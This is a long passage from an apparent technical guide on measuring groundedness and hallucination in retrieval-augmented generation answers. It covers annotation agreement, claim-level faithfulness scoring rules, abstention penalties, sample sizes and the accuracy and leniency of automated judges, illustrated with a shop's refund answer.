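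Two people labeled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. They agreed on whether a response contained an error in 91.8% of cases, but their agreement on which words were wrong was only 78.8%.

Even careful annotators miss many errors. Yu and colleagues report in their paper on the RT4CHART detector that relabeling 408 RAGTruth responses increased the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Span counts depend partly on how finely annotators divide the text, but missed errors also distort scores, because a detector that finds one is marked down for a false alarm. Still, *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG benchmark its researchers knew of with human-marked spans fine enough to score a detector token by token.

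Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ is a more recent dataset, with 3,224 labeled answers and source texts of up to 94,000 characters. Its 18 annotators labeled whole sentences as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. A supplementary sentence, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article", makes no factual claim about the question.

Their written guide settles many of the disputes that the shop's annotators would have:

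- Paraphrases, arithmetic and conclusions drawn from the article count as supported.
- Annotators may look up general terms, but not particular people, events or dates. If the article mentions only "Docter", a sentence that calls him Pixar's Chief Creative Officer is "not mentioned".
- If two labels fit equally well, the annotator chooses the stricter one.

In the first round, two people labeled each sentence, and up to four more joined if the two disagreed. The researchers then removed several low-performing annotators and assigned three people to each remaining answer. The majority decided each sentence's label, and the whole answer took the label of its worst sentence. 35% of the answers were labeled unfaithful. The researchers had picked questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so this figure isn't a natural error rate.

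After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.46. Chen and colleagues call this fair to good and attribute it to difficult, ambiguous material. The shop's short help pages should be easier to label.

Kappa can mislead when almost every claim is supported. For two annotators, it equals (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In one experiment in *ragR* (2026), one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29. Observed and expected agreement were both 29/30, so kappa was 0. A report should give the observed agreement next to kappa.

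### Settling disagreements

Someone then has to adjudicate, or decide the final label where annotators disagree. A language model can help find errors that all the annotators missed. To relabel 2,675 RAGTruth responses, Yu and colleagues used a model to flag 1,546 whose original labels looked doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They also checked 70 responses on which the model and the original label agreed, and found more than 98% of those labels correct.

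Using a model this way can bias the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two people to review news summaries on which the original labels and two models did not all agree. When both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. The original labels may well have been wrong, but the reviewers had also read the models' reasons before deciding. It is safer to have adjudicators record a judgment based on the source and the answer before seeing the model's objection.

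### Scoring abstentions

If the shop counts only unsupported claims, an assistant that replies "I don't know" to everything will get a perfect score. If it counts only correct answers, the assistant loses no points for guessing wrong. Building on earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, do Rosario and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −4 for a wrong answer. A system that is right with probability p can expect p − 4(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than it would get by abstaining only if p is above 0.8.

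They also gave −4 for any answer to the 18 questions that the documents could not answer, even if it was true. They asked each product these questions three times. Google's product answered 53 times out of 54, and 33 of those answers were factually correct, so a test of accuracy alone would have marked most of them correct. Google's product ranked first on plain accuracy, at 96.8%, but OpenAI's led under the penalty rule. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product answered the unanswerable questions least often but came last of the three under the penalty rule.

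Under this rule, refusing everything still earns 0, which beats any system with a negative score. The shop can fix this by using its sufficiency labels to penalize needless refusals:

| Reply | Context suffices | Context does not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Supported answer to the whole question | +1 | Recheck the sufficiency label |
| Answer with an unsupported claim | −4 | −4 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 |

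A reply that answers the supported part of a question and declines the rest counts as a correct abstention.

On a test set of 100 questions, 80 of which have sufficient context, an assistant that refuses everything scores −60. One that always answers, giving 76 supported and 24 unsupported answers, scores −20. A more selective assistant might give 74 supported and 4 unsupported answers and refuse 5 questions needlessly and 17 correctly, for a score of 70. The weights are a choice, and a medical service might set the penalty for an unsupported answer well above 4, so the shop should publish the counts as well as the total.

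### How many claims to label

Suppose the shop labels 300 claims and finds 8% unsupported. If the claims were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 300), or about 3 percentage points. The true rate would plausibly lie between 5% and 11%.

Claims from the same answer are not independent, though, because one misread passage can make several of them wrong. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer. With 10 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 claims then give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the margin of error grows by a factor of √1.9 to about 4 points.

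With the same labeling effort, the shop would get a more precise estimate by labeling three randomly chosen claims from each of 100 answers than ten from each of 30. This lowers the design effect to 1.2 and the margin of error to about 3.4 points. If the shop doesn't know the correlation, it can estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole answers and recalculating the rate.

Repeated runs of the same question don't make the test set larger. In a study by Do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's product gave an answer in 22.2% of 54 trials on unanswerable questions, with an interval of 13% to 35%. Those trials came from only 18 questions, so the interval should probably be wider.

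On a small test set, chance can cause large changes in scores. In Commey's experiment, a generic prompt lowered one model's pass rate on RAG questions from 93.3% to 80%, but with only 15 test cases, that was a drop from 14 passes to 12. The choice of annotator can affect results as much. In the comparison of RAG with a compiled wiki, which used 50 claims per system, the two systems' support rates were 78% and 86% based on one annotator's labels, but both were 78% based on the other's.

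The test set needs enough questions of each rare type to estimate that type's failure rate separately. If the shop includes 30 questions with conflicting passages and sees no failures, the true failure rate on such questions could still be almost 10%. If it has deliberately added many rare cases, it must weight each question type by its share of real traffic when calculating the overall failure rate.

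## Scoring an answer claim by claim

To compute most groundedness scores, software splits the answer into claims, checks each one against the retrieved context, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. Evaluators first have to set several rules, such as how finely to split a sentence. Depending on those rules, the headphone shop's refund answer can score from 0 to 0.86.

### The standard procedure

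Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, give a formula that many later tools use. If S is the set of statements in an answer, and V is the set of those that the passages support, the faithfulness score is

F = |V| / |S|

A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the retrieved context. The first prompt contains the user's question and the answer, and instructs the model to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. Including the question helps because a reply such as "Within 30 days" means little without it. The second prompt contains the retrieved context and the list of statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then a yes or no, and the software counts the yes verdicts. Neither prompt needs a reference answer, so a team can score unlabeled answers.

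The passages support the refund answer's claims about the 30-day return window and the refund to the original card. They don't support its other two claims, about free shipping and store returns, so the answer scores 2/4, or 0.5.

A simpler method is to ask a model to mark the whole answer out of 10. Es and colleagues compared this with the Ragas score on 50 questions about recent events. ChatGPT answered each question twice, once with the introduction of a Wikipedia page and once without, and two people chose the more faithful answer. The Ragas score matched their choice in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for marks out of 10 and 54%, barely above chance, for asking the model directly which answer was better. However, the test was fairly easy because one answer in every pair had no source, so it doesn't show how well the method separates two answers that both drew on the passages.

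### Where the method came from

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023), published a few months before Ragas, popularized splitting long answers into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It built on older research that compared summaries by their units of content.

FActScore evaluated three systems on biographies of 183 people, with annotators checking each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single verdict per sentence would hide. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the facts in a ChatGPT biography and 71.5% in one from Perplexity AI, which could search the web. Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, the paper also introduced an automatic version, whose estimates came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

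FActScore compares an answer with a source that the evaluator chooses, while Ragas compares it with the passages the model received. When FActScore was used to check Perplexity AI against Wikipedia, an answer could have lost points for accurately repeating a claim from a web page if Wikipedia didn't support that claim.

FActScore rests on three assumptions, which Min and colleagues state openly:

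- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact matters equally.
- The source does not contradict itself.

Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but a shop's help pages may not. People can disagree about whether "five business days" supports "within a week", a wrong shipping price harms customers more than a wrong color name, and an old page may conflict with a new one.

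Researchers have since extended the method. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) applies claim-level scoring to images, audio and video. Ragas's documentation now includes an option to use a small, free classifier instead of a large language model for the checking step. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) writes each medical claim as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "ibuprofen – may cause – GI bleeding", so it can look the claim up in a medical database as well as in the retrieved text.

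### How the rules change the score

The first choice is how finely to split the answer into claims. The sentence about the 30-day window could count as one claim or as three: the customer can return the headphones, the window is 30 days from purchase, and the refund is full. The sentence about stores could count as two, since it implies both that stores accept returns and that every store does. With the finer split, the passages support four of the answer's seven claims, and its score rises from 0.5 to 0.57 even though the text hasn't changed.

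Splitting too coarsely can distort the score more. If the assistant had combined its sentences into two, pairing the return window with free shipping and the card refund with store returns, a checker that judged whole sentences would reject both and give a score of 0. Models also differ in how finely they split. Ji and colleagues left one model out of their main comparison partly because it produced only 1.19 claims per answer, while the others produced three to five. Scores are comparable only if the same model splits every answer with the same instructions.

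Pronouns can also make the score too low. Suppose the third sentence had read "It goes to the card you paid with". A checker given only this sentence can't determine whether "it" means the refund, so it may reject a supported claim and reduce the score to 0.25. The splitting step should replace each pronoun with the thing it refers to.

The checker may also receive the passages separately. MiRAGE compared each statement with one document at a time because all the documents together were too long for its model. The statement "The full refund goes to your original card" could then fail, because the promise of a full refund is in passage 1 and the card is mentioned only in passage 2.

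Some evaluators give half a point for partial support. A lenient judge might decide that the help pages partly support the store claim, since they do allow returns, and raise the score to 2.5/4, or 0.63. Min and colleagues argue against partial labels because people disagree about what counts as partial. They prefer to split the claim further until each part can be judged yes or no. Half points also hide the difference between an answer with ten half-supported claims and one with five fully supported claims and five invented ones, since both score 0.5.

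Evaluators also need a rule for common knowledge. Suppose the assistant had added, "Business days don't include weekends." Neither passage mentions this. The score is 3/5 if the evaluator accepts common knowledge, 2/5 if it doesn't, and 2/4 if it leaves such sentences out of the count. A tool from CloudServe Infotech explicitly exempts common knowledge, while Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a vendor's guide, recommends forbidding outside knowledge in the prompt because judges tend to mark true statements as supported even when the passages don't support them.

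The last choice, which often affects the score most, is whether a claim fails when the passages neither support nor contradict it. If only contradicted claims fail, the store claim passes and the score is 0.75.

| Rule applied to the refund answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer passes only if every claim has support | Fails | 0 |
| Four claims, each needs support | 2/4 | 0.50 |
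| Seven finer claims, each needs support | 4/7 | 0.57 |
| Four claims, half a point for partial support | 2.5/4 | 0.63 |
| Four claims, each fails only if contradicted | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Seven finer claims, each fails only if contradicted | 6/7 | 0.86 |

Even descriptions of the same metric can differ. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes the Ragas faithfulness score as the number of contradicting statements divided by all statements. On the refund answer that would be 0.25, and lower would be better. DeepEval computes its faithfulness metric in one of three ways, depending on a setting. In one of them, a specialized model answers three questions about the whole text without counting claims. A report should therefore give the tool's settings and version as well as the metric's definition.

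It is clearer to count refusals separately, as in the scoring scheme for abstentions above. "I could not find this in the documentation" contains no claim about returns, so Langfuse recommends that the splitting step ignore it. The answer then has no claims, and the formula becomes 0/0. Min and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over the answers in which a model responds. Trustwise, another vendor, designed its metric to give some refusals a low score, as a sign that the retriever missed the right passage. It also notes that a model can still score high by refusing and then listing some of the passages it received.

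### An answer without sources that scored 0.978

Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show what can go wrong when a metric passes claims that the retrieved passages don't address. They tested five retrieval methods and a baseline with no passages on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and DeepEval scored them.

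| | Faithfulness | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The system given no passages got the highest faithfulness score, 98%. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval by default fails only claims that the context contradicts, and an empty context can't contradict anything. HexDocs' *Faithfulness Metric*, which documents a version of DeepEval for another programming language, gives the formula. The judge marks each claim "yes", "no" or "idk" (not mentioned), and the score is (yes + idk) / total. With no passages, every claim should be marked "idk", for a score of exactly 1. The missing 2% presumably comes from errors by the judge.

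The same rule distorts scores when the context contains little information. If a retriever returns a table of contents, almost nothing in the answer will contradict it. A better retriever returns specific facts that the model can get wrong, so the score may fall when retrieval improves.

Counting only contradictions as errors also limits what the other five scores show. Bal and Puhan conclude from the uniform scores of about 0.9 that their prompt, which tells the model to use only the passages, reliably suppresses hallucination. But under this rule a model could add any number of unsupported details without losing points. The scores suggest that contradictions were fairly rare, but they don't show how often the model went beyond its sources.

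A team can test in an afternoon whether its scorer accepts claims that the passages don't address. The team takes answers the system has already written, replaces their passages with random ones from the same collection, and scores the answers again. If the scorer requires support, nearly every claim should now fail. If the score stays high, the scorer is accepting claims without support. The answers must stay the same, because a system that answers again without useful passages may refuse, and a refusal contains few claims that could fail.

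When the context is empty or off topic, a scorer that records "contradicted" and "not mentioned" separately will return a large share of "not mentioned" verdicts. Low answer relevance can also be a warning, as in Bal and Puhan's baseline. DeepEval's *penalize_ambiguous_claims* option, which is off by default, makes unmentioned claims fail. Turning it on should lower the refund answer's score from 0.75 to 0.5.

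Ji and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by publishing two rates. Their faithfulness score is the share of claims that the evidence entails, and their hallucination rate is the share it contradicts. Claims that the evidence doesn't settle count toward neither. The refund answer would score 50% and 25%, and the missing 25% tells the reader how much the assistant added on its own. (This is a narrower use of "hallucination" than the one adopted here.)

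### What an average hides

Even when the retrieved passages support 97% of a system's claims, many of its answers can contain an unsupported claim. Suppose each answer contains 10 claims, and the passages support each one with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that the passages support all 10 is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, so about 26% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim.

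Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. The biographies that Perplexity AI wrote in Min and colleagues' study averaged about 41 facts each. If 97% of claims were supported, roughly 70% of answers of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim. For 95% of 10-claim answers to contain none, about 99.5% of claims would have to be supported.

Errors within an answer are not independent. Min and colleagues found that all three systems made more errors toward the end of a biography, probably in part because one early mistake led to others. At the same claim-level error rate, clustered errors affect fewer answers. With 10 claims per answer and 3% of claims unsupported, the share of flawed answers could be as low as 3%, if every flawed answer is wrong throughout, or as high as 30%, if no answer has more than one error. A team can't work out this share from the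 claim-level rate alone, so it should count flawed answers directly.

The claim-level rate is better for comparing two versions of a system, because it uses more of the information in each answer and reflects small improvements. The answer-level rate is better for deciding whether to release a product, because customers receive whole answers and usually can't tell which sentence to distrust. However, it penalizes long answers, so comparisons should use the same questions and report the average number of claims per answer.

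There are also two ways to average claim scores across several answers, which are to take the mean of the answers' scores or to pool all the claims. Suppose one answer makes a single supported claim and another makes ten, of which the sources support five. The mean of the two scores is 0.75, but the pooled rate is 6/11, or 0.55. FActScore uses the mean, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling estimates how often a randomly chosen claim is supported.

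Pass marks can be misleading too. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, so an answer passes even if the context contradicts half of its claims. A 98% pass rate at that setting is therefore little indication of how many answers were free of errors. DeepEval's strict mode gives 1 to a perfect answer and 0 to any other, so the average is the share of answers that were perfect.

Neither rate reflects how much harm an error does. The shop could weight claims about deadlines and costs at 3 and all others at 1. The refund answer's claims would then weigh 3 for the return window, 3 for shipping, 1 for the card and 1 for stores, giving a weighted score of 4/8, the same 0.5 as before. The weights would still help the shop decide what to fix first. Correcting the shipping claim would raise the weighted score to 7/8, while finding support for the store claim would raise it only to 5/8. Without weights,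 either fix would raise the score to 3/4.

Severity-weighted scores are useful when some errors do much more harm than others, as in medicine, law or finance. However, someone has to justify the weights, and annotators should assign them before seeing which claims failed. A simpler option is to report a separate error rate for safety-critical claims, since an overall rate can hide how often they fail. Ji and colleagues do this for claims that link a drug to a disease or a side effect. For one of the medical models they tested, the checker marked 20.6% of all claims as contradicted by the retrieved text, but 41.8% of the safety-critical ones.

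Padding can also inflate any average over claims. If the assistant added four easy facts from the help pages, its score would rise from 2/4 to 6/8, but it would still misinform the customer about shipping. Counting unsupported claims per answer, weighted or not, removes the incentive to pad.

### Adding more scores

An answer can score high on groundedness and still be poor, so recent evaluations report other scores as well. Sutradhar and colleagues tested two systems on simulated office emails and measured faithfulness of 0.88 to 0.93 but completeness of only 0.41 to 0.67. Most of what the systems wrote was supported, but they left out much of what the question required.

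Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, found an even wider gap between faithfulness and correctness. The most faithful of their five models scored 0.859 on faithfulness and 0.303 on factual correctness, measured against expert-written answers. The retriever found the right passage for only 28.5% of the questions, so the model's answers were often faithful to the wrong passage.

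Combining such scores into one number hides the gap again. Sutradhar and colleagues' composite gives faithfulness a weight of 0.15, so a system whose faithfulness fell from 0.9 to 0.5 would lose only 0.06 points overall. They say they chose the weights based on their own sense of what matters, emphasizing usefulness to the person asking. A team that adopts a composite should also set a separate minimum for groundedness.

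*RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) reports seven scores. Two rate the retrieved passages, one for whether each passage is useful and the other for whether the passages together cover every part of the question. Three rate the answer's clarity, relevance and completeness. The sixth is a strict version of faithfulness, and the seventh measures whether the judge gives stable results.

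RAGVUE's strict faithfulness score requires names, places and dates in a claim to match the evidence exactly, though it accepts paraphrase elsewhere. A partly supported claim counts as a failure. For stability, the software repeats a metric with different judge models and settings and computes

agreement = 1 − (highest score − lowest score)

If three judges gave the refund answer 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the agreement would be 0.75. Murugaraj and colleagues stress that high agreement doesn't make a score correct, since the judges may share a bias. Low agreement is more informative because it identifies answers a person should read.

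A comparison of RAGVUE with Ragas used 100 machine-written answers, some of them deliberately incomplete, off-topic or false. Mean faithfulness was 0.52 under Ragas and 0.40 under RAGVUE. One question was whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and the answer was effectively no, despite a lack of strong evidence. Ragas scored its faithfulness at 1.0 and RAGVUE at 0.0. RAGVUE also gave the answer 0 for completeness and showed that the retrieved passages covered only a third of what the question required.

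Murugaraj and colleagues attribute the difference to Ragas checking only for contradictions. But its published prompt instructs the model to judge whether the context supports each statement, so the fault may lie in how the model split or judged this odd sentence. Ragas also has a groundedness metric, which scored the same answer 0.0. The study didn't compare Ragas or RAGVUE with human labels, so it shows that they disagree but not which is more accurate. RAGVUE's practical benefit is that its separate scores can help locate a problem, for example in the retriever when coverage is low.

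### Estimating whether an unsupported claim is true

All of these scores treat a true addition and a false one alike. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object to this. They argue that "hallucination" should mean a false claim, and that users care more about false claims than about unsupported ones. Their method, FRANQ, estimates the probability that each claim is true:

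P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

FRANQ uses a small trained model to estimate the probability that the passages entail the claim. For long answers, it computes the two conditional terms from the probabilities that the language model assigns to its own words. The term for claims that follow from the passages uses those probabilities with the passages in the prompt. The term for claims that don't follow uses the probabilities of the same words with the passages removed, so it depends only on the model's training. FRANQ then calibrates both estimates on a few hundred labeled claims so that they can be read as probabilities.

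In an example with invented numbers, the passages have a 0.1 probability of entailing the claim that stores accept returns. The claim has a 0.95 probability of being true if they entail it and 0.7 if they don't. FRANQ would estimate the probability that the claim is true as 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.73. The claim would fail if scored on groundedness alone. With FRANQ, the shop could have a person check it and delete only claims with much lower estimates.

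The measured gains are modest. Fadeeva and colleagues tested how well different methods rank false claims above true ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. On long answers by a small Llama model, their main version scored 0.140 and the best simple method scored 0.117. With a larger Llama model, a simple method scored higher, 0.102 against 0.081. On short answers by the small model, the scores were almost identical, 0.631 and 0.629. The method requires access to the model's word probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

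It is harder to label whether a claim is true than whether a source supports it. When the researchers had GPT-4o label claims using web search, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels were right only about 40% of the time. The researchers then reviewed every claim labeled "false" or "unverifiable" by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on one part of the dataset.

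FRANQ can also give a false claim a high score when the retrieved documents are wrong. The shop's outdated 30-day window follows directly from passage 1, and the model would copy it with high confidence, so the estimate might be 0.94. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a similar situation by inserting plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. In that test, the model's confidence without the passages was the best guide to whether a claim was true, even for claims that matched the passages, because it could reveal a conflict with what the model had learned. That works for famous dates and places, but a language model is unlikely to have learned that one shop changed its return policy last month.

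## Choosing a judge and checking that it is right

Scoring an answer claim by claim requires a judge, a model that decides whether the retrieved context supports each claim. Its mistakes affect the score. If the judge approves half of the assistant's unsupported claims, the headphone shop could report half the true error rate. A team has to choose a judge it can afford to run and measure how often it is wrong.

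### Three kinds of judge

Researchers train an entailment classifier on pairs of texts that people have labeled. Given a passage and a claim, the classifier returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. In the refund answer, the classifier should give the highest probability to contradiction for the shipping claim and to "neither" for the claim about stores.

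Many of these classifiers can process only about 512 tokens at a time, so the software compares the claim with one passage after another and keeps the best match. A claim that combines facts from two passages may then fail the check.

Developers have also trained small models to check machine-written text against documents. A shortage of labeled errors makes this difficult. *MiniCheck* (2024) addressed the shortage by using GPT-4 to create realistic but challenging factual errors and training small models on them. The training teaches a model to check every fact in a claim and to recognize support spread over several sentences. The best model, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. Prices have changed since 2024, so a team would need to redo that calculation for the models it is considering.

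Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, offers the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which it also uses to rank language models on a public leaderboard. HHEM takes a source and the text to be checked and returns a score from 0 to 1, where a low score means the source doesn't support the text. The user chooses the cutoff. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), many of whom worked at Vectara, report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that the open version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth and keeps the other details confidential.

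A prompted language model is a general-purpose model that receives the passages, the claim and written instructions. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a sentence and the passage it cited. In the prompt, they suggested checking whether one could accurately say "according to the citation" before the sentence, much like the test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed. GPT-4o then had to answer "Full Support", "Partial Support" or "No Support".

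A team can change a prompted judge's rule by editing the prompt, for instance to specify whether arithmetic counts as support. A trained classifier usually needs new training data for the same change. A prompted judge can also name the relevant passage and explain its verdict, which saves reviewers time.

### Cost, context length and accuracy

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared all three kinds of judge on the same sentences from three datasets. The prompted judge was a 14-billion-parameter model that assessed one sentence at a time. The accuracy figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

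| | Entailment classifier | MiniCheck | Prompted 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Short factual answers (RAGBench) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Context length | Often about 512 tokens | Varies by version; long texts may need splitting | Usually the whole retrieved context |
| Explanation | None | None | On request |
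| Typical error | Rejects claims that combine passages | Less reliable on text unlike its training data | Approves claims with only partial support |

On RAGTruth, MiniCheck needed about 717 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, while the prompted model needed 20,376 billion, or 28 times as many. The extra computation made little difference to accuracy on RAGTruth but a large difference on meeting summaries.

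MiniCheck was also more accurate on RAGTruth when given the whole context at once (0.83) than when given one chunk at a time (0.79). Bouke cut every context to 1,800 tokens, so the results don't show how these judges handle long documents. A team should also check whether its judge shortens long passages, because this caused false rejections in the comparison of RAG with a compiled wiki.

Tamber and colleagues compared judges on four sets of summaries using balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of unsupported items that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of supported items that it passes). GPT-4o averaged 77% with its best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck averaged 74%, and the open version of HHEM averaged 67%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model of about the same size as that MiniCheck, scored between 58% and 68%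 depending on the prompt. A team that can run only a small model should therefore start with one trained for checking.

A team with a lot of traffic could run a small judge on every answer and send only the flagged claims to a larger model. This reduces false alarms cheaply, but any errors the small judge misses will never reach the larger model.

### Why high agreement can mean little

How often a judge agrees with people is a misleading measure of its quality when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose people have labeled 1,000 of the shop's claims and found 50 unsupported, and the judge also flags 50, but mostly different ones. The judge has missed most of the unsupported claims, yet it agrees with people on at least 90% of the 1,000.

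| | People say unsupported | People say supported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 20 | 30 |
| Judge passes | 30 | 920 |

The judge agrees with people on 940 of 1,000 claims (94%) but misses 30 of the 50 unsupported claims. A judge that approved every claim would agree with people more often, on 95% of claims.

The problem shows up in kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Here the judge and the people each flag 5% of claims. If they flagged claims at random, they would agree on flagging 0.25% and on passing 90.25%, for an expected agreement of 90.5%. The actual 94% is only 3.5 points higher, out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is 3.5/9.5, or 0.37. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

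In *Unjamming Deferrals* (November 2026), Farinas, Garcia and colleagues built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people scored 39 of its answers for groundedness from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 scored the same answers using the same rubric, the retrieved passages and three worked examples. The average scores were almost identical, at 1.63 for the people and 1.67 for GPT-5.4.

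However, the judge gave the same score as the people on only 28 of the 39 answers, and the weighted kappa was 0.40. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so a one-point difference on this scale counts half as much as a two-point difference. The averages matched because scores that were too high and too low largely canceled out. A vague rubric probably didn't cause the disagreement, since the three people agreed closely with each other, with an average weighted kappa of 0.87.

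With only 39 answers, a kappa of 0.40 is a rough estimate. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a different setup of the same chatbot model, they got 0.389. They call 0.400 "moderate" agreement and 0.389 "fair", but these conventional labels mean little near a cutoff. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so a team shouldn't compare kappas from datasets with very different error rates. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful in practice because they show which kind of mistake the judge makes.

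### Lenient verdicts

Much larger comparisons come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur and colleagues studied the answers that 45 systems gave to 36 questions in the 2024 round. GPT-4o and a group of human assessors trained by NIST each judged about 11,000 pairs of a sentence and the first passage it cited.

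On 22 of the questions, the assessors labeled the pairs from scratch. They chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time, and the published label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, choosing "No Support" for 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors, and often choosing "Partial Support" instead.

On the other 14 questions, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some assessors may have accepted a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves, so the higher agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those questions.

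The assessors made mistakes too. Another person judged 537 of the disagreements from scratch and agreed with GPT-4o in about half of them and with the original assessor in about a third. Some assessors had overlooked evidence in the middle of a passage, and others had apparently relied on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored unsupported details at the end of a sentence, confused police with security specialists, or gave a sentence partial credit because the passage was on the same theme. The reviewer may also have been fairly lenient, since they chose "Full Support" for half of the pairs.

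TREC's next round used a newer, open model, GPT-OSS 120B, as the judge, and it was also lenient. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared it with human assessors on 17 questions. The model gave almost every system a higher support score than the assessors did. One system scored 0.41 with the assessors and 0.68 with the model, which moved it up about a dozen places.

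The overall rankings were still similar, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 in the 2024 study, where 1 means identical rankings. A lenient judge can therefore tell a strong system from a weak one, even though its scores are too high to report as rates of support.

The simplest remedy is a stricter prompt, such as one that tells the judge to reject doubtful claims. A team can also treat "Partial Support" as a failure, since many of the disagreements in the 2024 study involved that label. Both changes will probably cause more false alarms, so the team has to measure specificity again. Worked examples may help, but Farinas and colleagues included three in their prompt and got a kappa of only 0.40.

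### Errors that judges miss

Almost any judge can spot an obvious mismatch, so a test made up of obvious errors can fail to reveal a poor one. Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, tested 12 models as judges on a mix of correct answers and answers paired with the wrong question and passages. All 12 had F1 scores between 0.94 and 1. A small Gemma model scored 0.94 even though its faithfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.37 with the average of all the judges.

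*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead tests detectors on hard cases. It contains summaries by ten language models of passages chosen because popular detectors often disagreed about their summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labeled 660 summaries. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached 58%, and the open version of HHEM reached 51%.

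The researchers chose the cases behind these figures for their difficulty, so the figures don't show how well judges work on ordinary answers. They used HHEM and GPT-4o, among other detectors, to select the cases, which probably lowered the scores of both. People also found the cases hard. Agreement between annotators was as low as zero in the first round and rose only after they discussed their differences. When Tamber and colleagues excluded the borderline labels, the best existing judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 69%.

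Planting errors gives a cleaner measure of sensitivity because the researchers know what the judge should find. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, a study from July 2026, plant each error in the passages instead of writing it into the answer:

1. They take a question and its passages, and change one fact everywhere it appears. In one example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games becomes 35%.
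2. A model answers the question from the altered passages. If it follows them, its answer says 35%.
3. A judge compares that answer with the original passages, without knowing what changed, and should flag the 35%.

The answers therefore have the wording and style of a real system's output. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered the same questions and judged all the answers. On the 275 questions that passed the researchers' quality checks, the judges caught 83% of the planted errors overall, and between 78% and 91% depending on the judge and answering model. They caught only 67% when the answer included both the original fact and the altered one. Most of the planted errors were plain contradictions of a single fact, so judges may miss more of the vaguer errors that systems make on their own.

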